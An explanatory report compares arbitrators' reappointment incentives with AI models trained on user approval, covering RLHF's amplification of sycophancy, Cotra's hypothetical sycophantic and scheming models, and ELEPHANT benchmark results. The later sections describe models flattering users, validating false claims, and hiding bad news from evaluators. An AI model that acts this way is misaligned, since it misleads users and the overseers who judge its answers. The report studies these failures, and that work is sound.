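# Reappointment incentives and approval-seeking in arbitrators, AI models and other decision-makers chosen by their users

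## How arbitrators and AI models come to be chosen by the people they serve

In arbitration, the parties to a dispute settle it outside the courts by agreeing to accept the decision (the award) of one or more private decision-makers, called arbitrators. The parties usually have a say in who the arbitrators are, so an arbitrator who wants more work needs future parties to choose him or her. AI chat models also depend on approval, because companies train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people who dislike one model can switch to another. Lawyers and AI researchers have debated, largely separately, whether such dependence distorts judgment.

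### Appointing a tribunal

In February 2010, companies in the Philip Morris tobacco group brought a claim against Uruguay. Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single variant, which left Marlboro Red on sale but not Marlboro Gold. It had also required health warnings to cover 80 per cent of the packet, up from 50 per cent. Philip Morris argued that these rules broke an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay, and asked for at least US$22.267 million. The case went to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank body that administers disputes between foreign investors and states.

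Philip Morris and Uruguay agreed on a tribunal of three. Each would appoint one member, and those two would agree on a president. If they could not, ICSID's Secretary-General would name one. According to ICSID's *Award* (2016), Philip Morris appointed Gary Born, an American, on 1 September 2010, and Uruguay appointed James Crawford, an Australian, on 24 September. Born and Crawford could not agree on a president, so the Secretary-General appointed Piero Bernardini, an Italian, in March 2011, more than a year after Philip Morris had filed its request for arbitration.

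Philip Morris appointed Born to the three-person tribunal, and Uruguay appointed Crawford. Arbitrators named by one side in this way are called party-appointed arbitrators. Neither man was his appointer's lawyer, and arbitration rules expect a party's appointee to be as impartial as the tribunal's president.

Each party's appointee sometimes voted against that party. In July 2013 all three members, including Uruguay's appointee, Crawford, ruled that the tribunal had jurisdiction, which Uruguay had contested. In July 2016 the tribunal dismissed every claim. It also ordered Philip Morris to bear the full cost of the arbitration and to pay Uruguay US$7 million towards its legal expenses, as the International Institute for Sustainable Development reported in *Philip Morris v. Uruguay*. Born, Philip Morris's appointee, agreed with almost all of the award but dissented in the company's favour on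 two points. That dissent alone is not evidence of bias. An arbitrator might have written it because he hoped for more work from investors, because he already read treaties that way and Philip Morris had picked him for it, or because he had found the better reading of this treaty.

Three-member tribunals on which each side appoints one arbitrator are the norm in international arbitration, according to Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*. Institutions such as ICSID make the appointment in only about a quarter of cases, mostly because a party has failed to name anyone or the two sides cannot agree. The Jay Treaty of 1794 between the United States and Great Britain already provided for party appointment. Rogers explains that the practice appeals to states because they give up some sovereignty when they let outsiders decide a dispute,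 and choosing one of those outsiders softens the loss. Party appointment was originally meant to prevent bias. Each side distrusted the other's national courts, and appointing an arbitrator of its own nationality ensured that the other side's legal culture did not dominate the tribunal. Most national laws let a party appoint almost anyone who has no improper conflict of interest, including people who are not lawyers.

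The other common method gives neither side an appointee of its own. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, uses it for disputes between investors and their brokers. FINRA (2026) describes the steps in a proposal to amend its rules. When a customer claims more than US$100,000, the case normally goes to three arbitrators. An algorithm draws three lists at random from those of FINRA's roughly 8,100 arbitrators who are available at the hearing location. One list has ten people qualified to chair a panel, another has fifteen "public" arbitrators, who lack disqualifying ties to the financial industry, and the third has ten people with such ties. Each separately represented party may strike up to four of the chairs, six of the public arbitrators and all ten of the industry people, for any reason, and then ranks the rest. FINRA combines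 the rankings and appoints the highest-ranked people.

Sometimes the parties' strikes leave no arbitrators on the list. Under the rules in August 2026, the algorithm then chose an arbitrator whom the parties had to accept unless they could show cause for removal. FINRA reports that these appointments were unpopular, that it had already begun offering parties a new list, and that it wanted to add this practice to the rules.

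An arbitrator who depends on party appointments for work needs one side to want them, while an arbitrator chosen from a list needs both sides not to strike their name. Arbitrators on a list therefore have a reason to avoid offending anyone, especially those who will see the list again.

### Pay and the next case

ICSID arbitrators earn US$500 per hour of work, plus travel allowances, according to ICSID's *Cost of Proceedings*. The two sides fund this through advances, which they normally split equally. The rate is the same for the president and the parties' appointees, and it does not depend on who wins. Arbitrators therefore earn nothing extra in the present case by siding with the party that appointed them.

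An arbitrator's income varies with the number of cases. At ICSID's standard rate, 400 hours of work bring in US$200,000, and a year without an appointment brings in nothing. A judge receives a salary whether or not the litigants liked the last judgment. Rogers quotes John O'Hara's 1988 remark that arbitrators, who earn only when they work, have a strong interest in keeping everyone as happy as possible. The sums can be much smaller than ICSID's. FINRA, for example, pays a replacement arbitrator US$300 for every four hours or less spent catching up on recordings or transcripts of earlier hearings.

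The reappointment incentive is the gain a decision-maker expects from being chosen again, to the extent that it depends on how he or she decides now. Its direction depends on who will do the choosing. A large brokerage firm is a repeat player, meaning that it expects many disputes and will choose arbitrators again. A customer who sues the firm over a lost retirement account is a one-time party and can't offer an arbitrator a second case. The next appointment may also come from someone outside the current dispute. Rogers cites the legal scholar Gus Van Harten's hypothesis that investment arbitrators have reason to favour investors as a class, because investors are the ones likely to appoint them again. Arbitrators also choose one another, as Born and Crawford tried to do when they looked for a president.

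### Four routes from appointment to decision

In *Blinding International Justice*, Puig (2016) distinguished four ways an appointment might bias a decision: compensation, affiliation, selection and epistemic effects.

Compensation effects, including the reappointment incentive, influence arbitrators through their income. Arbitrators need some foresight to respond to them, because the reward comes in a later case.

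An affiliation effect occurs when arbitrators favour whoever appointed them because they know who made the appointment, even without any reward. Sergio Puig, who teaches law at the University of Arizona, described it in a blog post, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, as a possible implicit bias that can affect arbitrators who are trying to stay neutral.

A selection effect arises earlier, when a party picks an arbitrator who already leans its way. The arbitrator then decides the case as he or she would have whoever made the appointment.

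An epistemic effect would work through what arbitrators know or take for granted. For example, if parties keep appointing arbitrators from one small professional circle, that circle's assumptions may go unquestioned on every tribunal, whichever side made the appointments.

Interpreting nearly all the evidence about arbitrators requires distinguishing selection, where parties appoint arbitrators who already favour their side, from affiliation, where arbitrators favour whoever appointed them. Suppose five of ten arbitrators would side with the investor on a disputed point of treaty law and five with the state, whoever had appointed them. If investors appoint from the first five and states from the rest, every vote goes to the appointer, although no arbitrator has changed position. If instead none of the ten has a settled view and each leans towards the side that made the appointment, every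 vote again goes to the appointer, and the published awards look the same.

An arbitrator may side with the party that appointed them because they already held that view or because the appointment influenced them. Random appointment would separate the two cases, since only an influenced arbitrator's vote would depend on which side made the appointment. Real parties choose their arbitrators, so Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, distrust conclusions from past awards. They instead assigned appointments at random in a survey of working arbitrators and found an affiliation effect, of roughly 20 percentage points on one question about costs.

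Selection and affiliation effects also call for different remedies. Under a blind appointment, the arbitrator does not learn which party made it. This removes the knowledge that an affiliation effect depends on, but parties can still pick arbitrators who sympathise with them. In this report, "drift" means a change in decisions in the chooser's favour caused by the appointment itself, by the hope of another appointment or, in an AI model, by training on approval. It does not include bias that selection explains.

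### How an assistant model is made

A language model is a program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on a vast body of writing until it continues text well, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may write more questions, because in exam papers one question often follows another.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model example requests with good answers and adjust it to produce similar answers, after which it behaves like an assistant.

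Preference training follows, and here approval enters directly. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Since nobody can rate every answer that a model will ever give, developers use these comparisons to build a second model, the reward model, which predicts what raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score r. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the standard formula that links scores to choices (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for this kind of training):

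P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The formula predicts that raters will choose A half the time if A and B have equal scores, and about 73 per cent of the time if A scores one point more.

Developers then train the assistant to favour answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised case that Shapira and colleagues analyse, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If a model gives a short answer and a long answer equally often, and the reward model scores the long one a point higher, the long answer's share rises from 50 to 73 per cent with β at 1. With β at 3 it reaches 95 per cent, so a mild preference among raters can lead the model to give the preferred kind of answer almost every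 time.

The raters are often not the people who will use the product. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three public collections of comparisons. Chatbot Arena gathers votes from real users on an open website. For its HH-RLHF collection, Anthropic paid crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as though they had written the request themselves. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries. Developers can also have another AI model rate answers against written criteria.

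The company then decides whether to release the new version. After the release, users rate answers with a thumbs up or down, ask for another attempt, come back the next day or stop using it. The company can use those signals when it trains and tests the next version.

Approval can therefore determine which answers training reinforces, which version the company releases, and which product people keep using. Reinforcement changes the model itself, so any resulting bias towards the user is drift. A company that tries two finished versions on users and releases the more popular one changes neither of them. This is selection, much like Philip Morris's search for an arbitrator or a user's decision to switch assistants. Selection and drift are separate only within a single round, because once a company uses its users' ratings in the next round of training, selection becomes a cause of drift.

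An arbitrator who adjusts a decision for the sake of future income has to think about that income, whereas training makes highly rated answers more probable whether or not the model represents anything about its own future.

### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers call the feared result sycophancy, which means agreeing with, validating or deferring to a user when accuracy or sound judgment requires correction. The user may state a view explicitly or imply it in a question, such as why so-called experts lie about climate change.

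If a model names Canberra as Australia's capital when asked neutrally, but Sydney when the user says he is sure it is Sydney, the user's opinion has changed its answer, which is sycophancy. A model that answers Sydney even to the neutral question has made an ordinary mistake, and agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy either. Shapira and colleagues therefore count how often a model endorses the user's position when that position is false, and exclude errors that occur even when the user expresses no view.

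Bhattacharjee and colleagues count a model's answer as inappropriate agreement when it validates a claim, preference or self-assessment that called for correction, qualification or resistance. Their automated grader therefore assesses the user's claim before the reply, with separate labels for claims that are contested, that rest on faith or values, or that no outsider could check. It treats strongly challenging a valid claim as a separate fault. On 299 test items, the grader matched the majority of the human judges 92 per cent of the time. Its assessment of a reply is only as reliable as its assessment of the claim, which is hardest to make on the moral and personal questions where a user may most want support.

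## Two views of arbitrators who depend on parties for their next case

Arbitrators and legal scholars disagree about whether arbitrators appointed by a party tend to drift toward favouring it. Critics, several of whom are leading arbitrators, think an arbitrator has a reason to please the side that chose them and may choose them again. Defenders reply that parties and fellow arbitrators notice favouritism and stop hiring arbitrators who show it. Both groups accept that arbitrators want more work, but they disagree about what kind of conduct gets it.

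### The moral hazard argument

Jan Paulsson, a founding partner of the arbitration firm Three Crowns, made the critics' case in a 2009 post on Wolters Kluwer's blog, *Are Unilateral Appointments Defensible?* He argues that the reason to accept a private person's ruling is that both parties trusted that person to decide. An arbitrator picked by only one side lacks this basis, since the other side has little reason to trust a stranger its opponent chose. Parties use the power to appoint as they use every other power in the case, to try to win, and each assumes the other is doing the same.

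Paulsson argues that parties who want three arbitrators, on the common view that three heads are better than one, could choose all three jointly or let an institution choose them. He also thinks that party appointment makes a split decision harder to accept than the ruling of a single arbitrator. A company that loses by two votes to one, with its own appointee in the minority, will tend to believe that it named a good arbitrator, that its opponent named a bad one, and that the bad one misled the president. It would have less reason to suspect this if it had lost before a sole arbitrator whom it helped to choose.

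In April 2010 Paulsson gave a lecture in Miami called "Moral Hazard in International Arbitration". In insurance, moral hazard means that insured people may take less care because someone else will pay for the damage. Similarly, an arbitrator who leans towards the appointing party may gain another appointment, while the other party is harmed if the decision is wrong. According to Mourre's summary of the lecture in *Are unilateral appointments defensible?* (2010), Paulsson denied that parties have any right to appoint arbitrators and thought the practice incompatible with impartial dispute resolution.

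Paulsson (2017), in *Shall We Have an Adult Conversation About Legitimacy?*, proposed a default rule rather than a ban. The two sides would agree on all three arbitrators, or an institution would appoint them. They could go back to naming one each only after a dispute had arisen, when they could judge how bitter it would be. He drew on the dissent of a Miami lawyer who had just sat in his first ICSID case as one of the two party appointees. The lawyer wrote that he had worked hard to neutralise the effect of his appointment, and that only the president had no inherent conflict. This is one arbitrator's account of feeling that pressure and trying to resist it, and it does not show that anybody's vote changed.

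Arbitrators can also face pressure that has nothing to do with fees. Rogers recounts the *Loewen* case, in which Canadian investors used the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to challenge a US$500 million judgment by a Mississippi court. The United States appointed a former federal judge to the tribunal. He later said publicly that, before he accepted, Justice Department officials had told him the country could lose NAFTA if it lost the case, and that he had told them he felt the pressure. The United States won. A ban on reappointment would not have prevented that conversation.

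Albert Jan van den Berg, another prominent arbitrator, came to share Paulsson's view after studying dissents, nearly all of which came from the losing party's appointee. Van den Berg (2015), in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent*, argues that party appointment may make arbitrators dependent in some way on their appointers, and that parties may now expect a dissent whenever they lose. In one of his examples, *RosInvestCo v Russia*, the tribunal decided that a particular treaty article gave it no jurisdiction. One member agreed, but added separately that nobody should take this as his opinion on similar clauses in other cases. Van den Berg asks why an arbitrator whose only duty was to decide the present case would write this, and whether he was concerned about future appointments. An innocent explanation is that the arbitrator did not want later tribunals to stretch a narrow ruling.

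Van Harten hypothesises that arbitrators have reason to favour investors as a class, even if no party rewards its own appointee. Investors bring the claims under investment treaties, so more of them have a reason to file if tribunals read the treaties generously. More cases mean more work for arbitrators in general, including those whom states appoint. Van Harten is especially concerned because these tribunals decide questions of public law, such as whether a statute is discriminatory, without adequate supervision by public judges.

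In *Who Decides Who Decides In International Investment Arbitration?*, Giorgetti (2013) answers critics of the system with ICSID's figures up to 2012. Tribunals upheld the investor's claims at least in part in 48 per cent of awards, declined jurisdiction in 22 per cent and rejected the claims in 30 per cent. These figures show that investors do not always win, but they cannot settle Van Harten's hypothesis, because nobody knows how many of the claims deserved to succeed.

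### The appointment dilemma

Two parties may both prefer an impartial tribunal and still fail to get one. Fernández-Armesto (2012), in *Salient Issues of International Arbitration*, compared the choice of arbitrators to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both act selfishly than if they cooperate. As Rogers reports the argument, both parties could name impartial arbitrators, but neither wants to risk being the only one that does.

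In an invented example, two companies dispute $10 million, and each has an even chance of winning if both appoint impartial arbitrators. If only one company appoints a partisan, its chance rises by ten percentage points, which is worth $1 million. Each partisan also adds $200,000 in delay and expense, which the companies share equally. The table shows one company's gain or loss compared with the outcome when both appointees are impartial.

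| | Opponent names an impartial arbitrator | Opponent names a partisan |
|---|---|---|
| **Company names an impartial arbitrator** | $0 | −$1.1 million |
| **Company names a partisan** | +$0.9 million | −$0.2 million |

The company is better off with a partisan arbitrator whatever its opponent does. The same is true for the opponent, so both choose partisans, who cancel each other out, and each company loses $200,000.

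The argument depends on partisans adding expense or harming the quality of the decision. Otherwise, two partisans would leave the companies in the same position as two impartial arbitrators would. To show the problems partisans can cause, Fernández-Armesto describes an appointee who wrote a 140-page dissent on why the award was void, and another who emailed the details of the tribunal's deliberations to the party that had appointed him.

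The dilemma does not depend on the reappointment incentive, because partisans who sincerely hold their views would produce it too.

### Why defenders trust the practice

The defenders doubt that naming a partisan gives a party any advantage. A three-member tribunal decides by majority, so a partisan's vote achieves nothing unless another member, usually the president, joins it. According to Rogers, defenders argue that open partisans alienate their colleagues and lose credibility with them. Arbitrators tell stories of tribunal members leaning away from a partisan colleague during a hearing.

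Paulsson concedes in his Wolters Kluwer post that reputation can discourage partisan appointments if enough arbitrators are known to be impartial. If a party names a partisan from outside that group, the other two members of the tribunal may deliberate without him. A party with a strong case would therefore be foolish to name anyone but a recognised impartial arbitrator, and a party with a weak case would gain little from a partisan. Paulsson still wants to change how arbitrators are appointed, because this protection depends on who else is on the tribunal and fails when the members do not know one another.

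Arbitrators who behave as partisans may also lose later work. A known partisan is unlikely to become president, because the other side or its appointee would object. Many arbitrators also act as counsel in other cases, where they advise clients on whom to appoint, and they may not recommend a former colleague whom the rest of the tribunal ignored. An unpublished 2015 paper by Anton Strezhnev, which Rogers cites, supports only the claim about presidents. Strezhnev found that arbitrators who had dissented later received fewer appointments as president, but he found no link between dissenting and later appointments by parties. Dissent is only a rough sign of partisanship, but an arbitrator who relies on party appointments may lose little work by being partisan.

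In *The Death of the Two-Headed Nightingale*, Charles Brower, who served as a judge on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, and Charles Rosenberg accuse Paulsson and van den Berg of presuming that party appointees act in bad faith. They attribute dissents in favour of the appointing party to selection, because parties appoint arbitrators who share their outlook, and deny that dependence on the party causes arbitrators to drift towards it. Van den Berg grants that a shared outlook may explain some dissents, but doubts that it can explain why the winning party's appointee never writes one.

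Brower and Rosenberg also argue that parties regard the process as legitimate partly because they can choose arbitrators. Legitimacy matters more in arbitration than in court because courts do not normally review whether an award was right, and the system relies on most losing parties to comply voluntarily. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, which Rogers cites, 79 per cent of respondents thought that party appointment gave a party more confidence in the process, and 66 per cent thought keeping it was desirable.

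States have sometimes made party appointment a condition of arbitrating. After the American Civil War, the United States claimed that Britain had broken its neutrality by supplying warships to the Confederacy. The two countries each appointed one member of a five-person tribunal, which ordered Britain to pay US$15.5 million in gold. The arbitrator V. V. Veeder, whom Rogers quotes, believed that without party appointment there would have been no treaty, no arbitration and no award. Giorgetti similarly argues that parties choose investment arbitration largely because they can choose who decides. She would keep party appointment, but make it easier to challenge unsuitable arbitrators and widen the pool from which parties choose.

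The survey shows that parties value having an appointee, but not that appointees decide well. Rogers also faults the defenders for considering mainly what the parties think, when an award may affect many people who had no part in choosing the tribunal. Paulsson thinks parties overlook that their opponent also gets an appointee, who is as likely to sway the president as their own.

Paulsson nevertheless admits that he cannot answer one argument for party appointment. A party may distrust the institution that would otherwise choose the tribunal, and may want to appoint one arbitrator itself to reduce the risk of a disastrous decision that nobody can appeal. That distrust is common; in the 2017 survey, only 7 per cent of respondents had a lot of confidence in institutions' ability to make good appointments. The case for abolishing party appointment therefore depends on how far parties can trust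 whoever would appoint arbitrators instead.

### What an adverse ruling costs the arbitrator

Another invented example shows what the two sides assume about money. A brokerage firm will bring ten more cases, each of which pays the arbitrator a fee of $5,000. A ruling against the firm lowers the arbitrator's chance of selection in each case by five percentage points. The expected cost to the arbitrator is:

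10 × $5,000 × 0.05 = $2,500

If the firm's opponent is a customer who will never need an arbitrator again, ruling against the customer costs the arbitrator nothing, so the arbitrator is $2,500 better off ruling for the firm. If the opponent is instead another firm that will also bring ten more cases and reacts to defeat in the same way, ruling against either firm costs the arbitrator $2,500. The arbitrator then has no financial reason to prefer one side.

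For the losses to cancel, both sides must also have a say in whether the arbitrator gets the next case. Under party appointment, only one side does. An arbitrator who relies on investors for work loses little work by displeasing a state, however often that state appears in arbitration. Klement and Neeman (2010), in *Private Selection and Arbitration Neutrality*, set this situation aside in a footnote. They consider it obvious that an arbitrator chosen by one party alone will favour that party, through both selection and incentives.

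The defenders would add the cost of a bad reputation. Suppose the arbitrator also hopes to preside in five other cases at the same fee, and a reputation for favouring the firm would reduce the chance of each by ten percentage points. The expected loss is another $2,500, which cancels the gain from pleasing the firm. But the arbitrator loses this work only if the people who choose presidents notice the favouritism. An arbitrator who leans only slightly, perhaps on the amount of damages, may keep a good reputation. The critics' argument has a similar weakness, because the firm can reward only the loyalty it can see.

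It is also unclear how strongly parties react to past rulings. Bloom and Cavanagh (1986) studied how employers and unions chose arbitrators for pay disputes, and later writers interpret their results differently. Klement and Neeman report that each side preferred experienced arbitrators, but also those whose past decisions tended to favor it. In *Reputational Concerns in Arbitration*, Iossa (2007) finds only weak evidence in the study that parties reward loyal arbitrators, and much stronger evidence that they value experience and qualifications. If Iossa is right, the five-percentage-point figure in the example may be too high.

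### When either side can veto

Under strike lists such as FINRA's, arbitrators have to stay acceptable to both sides. According to the economist Orley Ashenfelter's work, each side strikes arbitrators whose decisions seem unusually favourable to the other, so arbitrators should avoid extreme decisions and try to decide as they expect other arbitrators would. It should then matter little which of them hears a case. *Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2013) reports that Ashenfelter and his co-authors found no consistent bias in arbitrators' decisions.

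Van den Berg ran such lists at the Netherlands Arbitration Institute for about eight years. In a comment on Paulsson's Wolters Kluwer post, he reported that the parties' preferences coincided in 70 to 80 per cent of cases, even though neither knew how the other had filled in its list. This suggests that parties often want the same people when neither can install a partisan.

Arbitrators can be interchangeable and still be inaccurate. If most of them undervalue a certain kind of injury, one who tries to predict the usual award will undervalue it too. The legal scholar Richard Posner suggested that arbitrators might also distort awards by giving each side a partial victory, so that neither can detect favouritism. Klement and Neeman describe the evidence for this as mixed, and more recent studies have found no support for it.

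### Ruling wrongly to look unbiased

Klement and Neeman argue that a veto can itself lead an honest arbitrator to decide wrongly. Arbitration is often confidential, and arbitrators usually need not give reasons, so parties considering an arbitrator may know only how often he or she ruled for each kind of party. If an honest arbitrator happens to hear several cases in which the employer is right, deciding them all correctly would look like prejudice against employees, whose lawyers might then strike the arbitrator from the next list.

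The 2010 version of the model has three kinds of arbitrator: those who always favour one side, those who always favour the other, and honest ones who know which party is right. Suppose, for illustration, that each kind makes up a third of the pool and that employers deserve to win half of all cases. An employee's lawyer sees that an arbitrator has ruled for employers twice in two cases. An arbitrator who favours employers always has that record, while an honest one has it a quarter of the time. The probability that this arbitrator favours employers is therefore:

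1 / (1 + 1/4) = 80 per cent

One ruling for each side would prove that an arbitrator was honest, because a biased arbitrator always rules for the same side. An honest arbitrator who has ruled for an employer once can therefore remove all suspicion by ruling against the employer in a second case, even if that employer is right. If lawyers come to expect honest arbitrators to do this, two rulings for employers become proof of bias, and the pressure to rule wrongly increases.

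Klement and Neeman assume that an honest arbitrator values a correct decision at 1 and an incorrect one at 0. A correct decision one case later is worth δ, which is below 1 because the arbitrator cares somewhat less about the future. They also assume that the arbitrator would make one wrong decision in order to make two correct ones afterwards, which requires δ + δ² to exceed 1, so δ must be above about 0.62. The arbitrator sacrifices one party's just claim in order to stay in work and decide later cases correctly, so the result does not depend on greed.

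The model also predicts that parties will prefer experienced arbitrators, whose reputations depend less on any single ruling and who so have less reason to distort one. Employers may even strike an inexperienced arbitrator who seems to favour employers, because they expect that arbitrator to rule against them to show a lack of bias.

Klement and Neeman compare three procedures for choosing an arbitrator. In the first, the institution assigns one at random. In the second, each party strikes one name from a list of three without knowing the candidates' past decisions. The third is the same, except that the parties know those decisions. Knowing them helps parties remove biased arbitrators, but it also gives honest arbitrators a reason to balance their records. The most accurate procedure depends on the conditions. In their model, an even record of wins and losses, a common piece of evidence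 for neutrality, is weaker evidence because it may include deliberate mistakes.

### Guessing in favour of the party that will return

The arbitrators in Iossa's model want to look competent. Only competent ones can find out which party is right, and only if they make the effort. The parties cannot tell which arbitrators are competent. Parties who expect to lose are more likely to settle beforehand, so those who reach arbitration tend to believe in their own case. A party therefore sees a ruling in its favour as a sign of competence. This gives an arbitrator who does not know who is right a reason to guess in favour of the party that might hire him again.

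Iossa uses a number ν, between 0 and 1, to represent how well informed the parties are. A company that is in the right always believes it is, and so does a company in the wrong unless it realises its error, which happens with probability ν. If each side is equally likely to be right, a company that believes in its case is correct with probability 1/(2 − ν), or 67 per cent when ν is 0.5.

Suppose that half of all arbitrators are competent and always decide correctly, and that the other half toss a coin. A company that believes in its case and wins will raise its estimate that the arbitrator is competent from 50 to 57 per cent. If it loses, its estimate falls to 40 per cent. Favouring the company is risky because in a quarter of disputes it knows that it is in the wrong, and a ruling in its favour then shows it that the arbitrator is incompetent. But if the award is confidential, other clients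 never learn of the mistake and will still hire the arbitrator at the usual rate. In Iossa's model, an arbitrator's later income equals the highest estimate of his competence that any future client holds. With these figures, an arbitrator who has no idea who is right has an expected income only about 2 per cent higher if he rules for the company than if he rules against it, but he gives up no accuracy by doing so.

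Publishing awards reduces this bias because other clients know that incompetent arbitrators tend to favour the returning party, and they think less of an arbitrator who does. When both parties are likely to return, Iossa finds no bias, and wanting another appointment improves decisions by giving competent arbitrators a stronger reason to find the right answer. She concludes that arbitration works best between corporations, and that disputes involving individuals belong in court.

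The two models seem to support opposite policies on disclosure. Klement and Neeman fear that honest arbitrators will rule wrongly if parties can see their past results, while Iossa fears that incompetent arbitrators will favour a returning party if only that party can see them. The models differ in their assumptions about arbitrators' motives and about who is likely to hire them again. Publishing the reasons for each decision might help with both problems. In Klement and Neeman's model, parties suspect the arbitrator because they can count the results but cannot check whether the decisions were right.

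### A sympathetic member as a check on groupthink

Rogers agrees with neither the critics nor the defenders. She thinks it is pointless to ask whether party appointees are biased, because all arbitrators are. Following the American legal realists, she argues that the law often fails to determine a single answer, so decision-makers inevitably rely on something besides the law. She thinks the questions that matter are which kinds of bias are legitimate and who enforces the limits.

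Rogers is particularly concerned about groupthink, in which a group that values consensus and civility fails to consider obvious alternatives. One proposed remedy is for members to take turns as devil's advocate, challenging whatever the others agree on. Rogers argues that party-appointed arbitrators already do much the same. Suppose a state's defence depends on how its ministries normally issue permits, and two arbitrators from other legal systems quickly agree that the explanation is implausible. An arbitrator appointed by the state for knowledge of its legal system can make them reconsider. Rogers also retains the original purpose of party appointment, which was to have both sides' legal cultures represented on the tribunal, and sees each appointee as a counterweight to the other.

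This role has limits, and Rogers wants more precise duties of impartiality to enforce them. An arbitrator can test the other arbitrators' reasoning without revealing the tribunal's secret deliberations to a party's counsel or discussing strategy with them. Surveillance recordings allegedly caught Slovenia's appointee doing both in a boundary dispute with Croatia.

A party appointee differs from an ordinary devil's advocate in ways that weaken the comparison. The devil's advocate role rotates, so nobody always challenges the group from the same side, and nobody gains from winning. A party appointee is likely to favour one side throughout the case and may hope for another appointment from it. It is also unclear how much party appointees challenge the rest of the tribunal. Rogers cites the high share of unanimous investment awards as evidence against the worst suspicions of partisanship, but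 groupthink would also produce unanimous awards.

Her defence also requires both sides to have a sympathetic member on the tribunal. If the investor's appointee presses the investor's best arguments during deliberations while the state's appointee tries to weigh everything evenly, the president hears the investor's case from both its lawyers and a colleague, but the state's case only from its lawyers. The tribunal could then be more biased than if neither side had a sympathetic member. This imbalance could arise because the state took the ideal of impartiality more literally, chose badly, or failed to appoint anyone and left the choice to an institution.

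Two well-matched appointees avoid that problem, but if their votes cancel out, the president in effect decides alone. Paulsson could then ask why the parties did not agree on a single arbitrator. Rogers's case depends on the president deciding better after hearing the two appointees argue.

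## Two views of AI models trained and chosen on user approval

A tribunal's president hears both sides of a dispute, but an AI model asked about a user's quarrel with a sister or landlord normally has only the user's account. Developers also train models to favour answers that people like. Some researchers' arguments imply that a model is at least as prone to side with its user as an arbitrator is to side with a client. Other work suggests that the comparison is weak, because a model earns no fees, people also like accurate answers, and models may agree with users for reasons unrelated to approval.

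### Pressure without a career

The reappointment incentive can fail if an arbitrator is close to retirement, misjudges what the client liked, or notices the temptation and resists it, as the Miami lawyer whom Paulsson cited said he did. Preference training can't fail in these ways, because it reinforces whatever raters liked, even if the model has no desire for approval.

Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, gave an early account of where this might lead. She imagines an eight-year-old who inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, without CVs or references. Some applicants are "saints", who want to look after the child's interests. Others are "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term or satisfies the letter of the instructions. A third group are "schemers", who have their own plans and behave well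 until they get the job.

The child could ask the applicants to explain their strategies, pick the one whose decisions are most like the child's own, or let each run the company for a trial period. A sycophant can pass all these tests because the child judges them. Cotra thinks training resembles this kind of hiring because it searches through many possible models and keeps one whose outward behaviour scores well.

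Her examples go well beyond flattery. A financial adviser model that earns approval when customers appear to make money might put their money into Ponzi schemes, which report excellent returns until they collapse. People would sometimes discover this and rate the behaviour poorly. The model might then become honest or get better at hiding bad news, and Cotra doubts that the evaluators could tell which had happened.

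The analogy with an eight-year-old running a conglomerate depends on the child's ignorance. Companies in arbitration have lawyers who can recognise a poor award. A rater comparing two recipes is little like the child, though one comparing two explanations of a blood test may be much more so. Cotra was writing about future models far more capable than the people judging them, so her argument applies to current models only to the extent that raters already cannot check what they are rating.

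### One quarrel, told from each side

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models side with whoever is asking. It uses posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and readers judge whether the writer was at fault. The researchers took 1,591 posts whose writers the readers had cleared, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o retell each story from the point of view of the other person, whom the readers had in effect found to be in the wrong.

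In one pair, a daughter asks whether she was wrong to refuse to help her mother, who had told her "you know nothing". In the other version, the mother asks whether she was wrong to say it. Each model judged the two versions separately and had to say whether the writer was at fault or not. GPT-4o found neither woman at fault, while Google's Gemini found only the mother at fault.

Using both versions distinguishes sycophancy from unusual moral views. A model that disagreed with Reddit about how daughters should treat their mothers would blame the daughter in both versions, but one that clears whichever of them is asking has no consistent view of the quarrel.

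The 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested cleared both sides in 48 per cent of pairs on average. The rate was 15 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22 per cent for GPT-5, 40 per cent for GPT-4o and 68 per cent for the smallest Llama model. The developers of these models all train on preferences, so such large differences suggest that approval alone does not determine the result.

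Cheng and colleagues did not give people both versions to judge, so there is no measured human figure to compare with the 48 per cent. They assume that people would endorse only one side, whatever their norms. But a person who read only the mother's version might well find her not at fault too, since people who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out what they did wrong. Other parts of the benchmark do include human answers. For example, models offered emotional validation in 72 per cent of replies to general requests for advice, against 22 per cent for people.

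The score also needs a baseline. A model that answered at random would clear both sides in 25 per cent of pairs. A lenient model that cleared 80 per cent of writers regardless of the story would clear both in 64 per cent. A high score may therefore reflect general leniency as well as deference to the user.

One remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried helps to separate these explanations. They rewrote the posts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the quarrel. GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40 to 35 per cent, and that of the largest Llama model tested rose from 67 to 68. If the models had been clearing people mainly because they were the user, the rate should have fallen much further. One-sided stories or simple leniency seem to explain much of the clearing. The rewrite had a larger effect on comforting language. When GPT-4o could answer freely,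 the share of pairs in which it validated both sides fell from 69 to 29 per cent. Whether the user was a party to the quarrel seems to have affected its sympathy much more than its verdicts.

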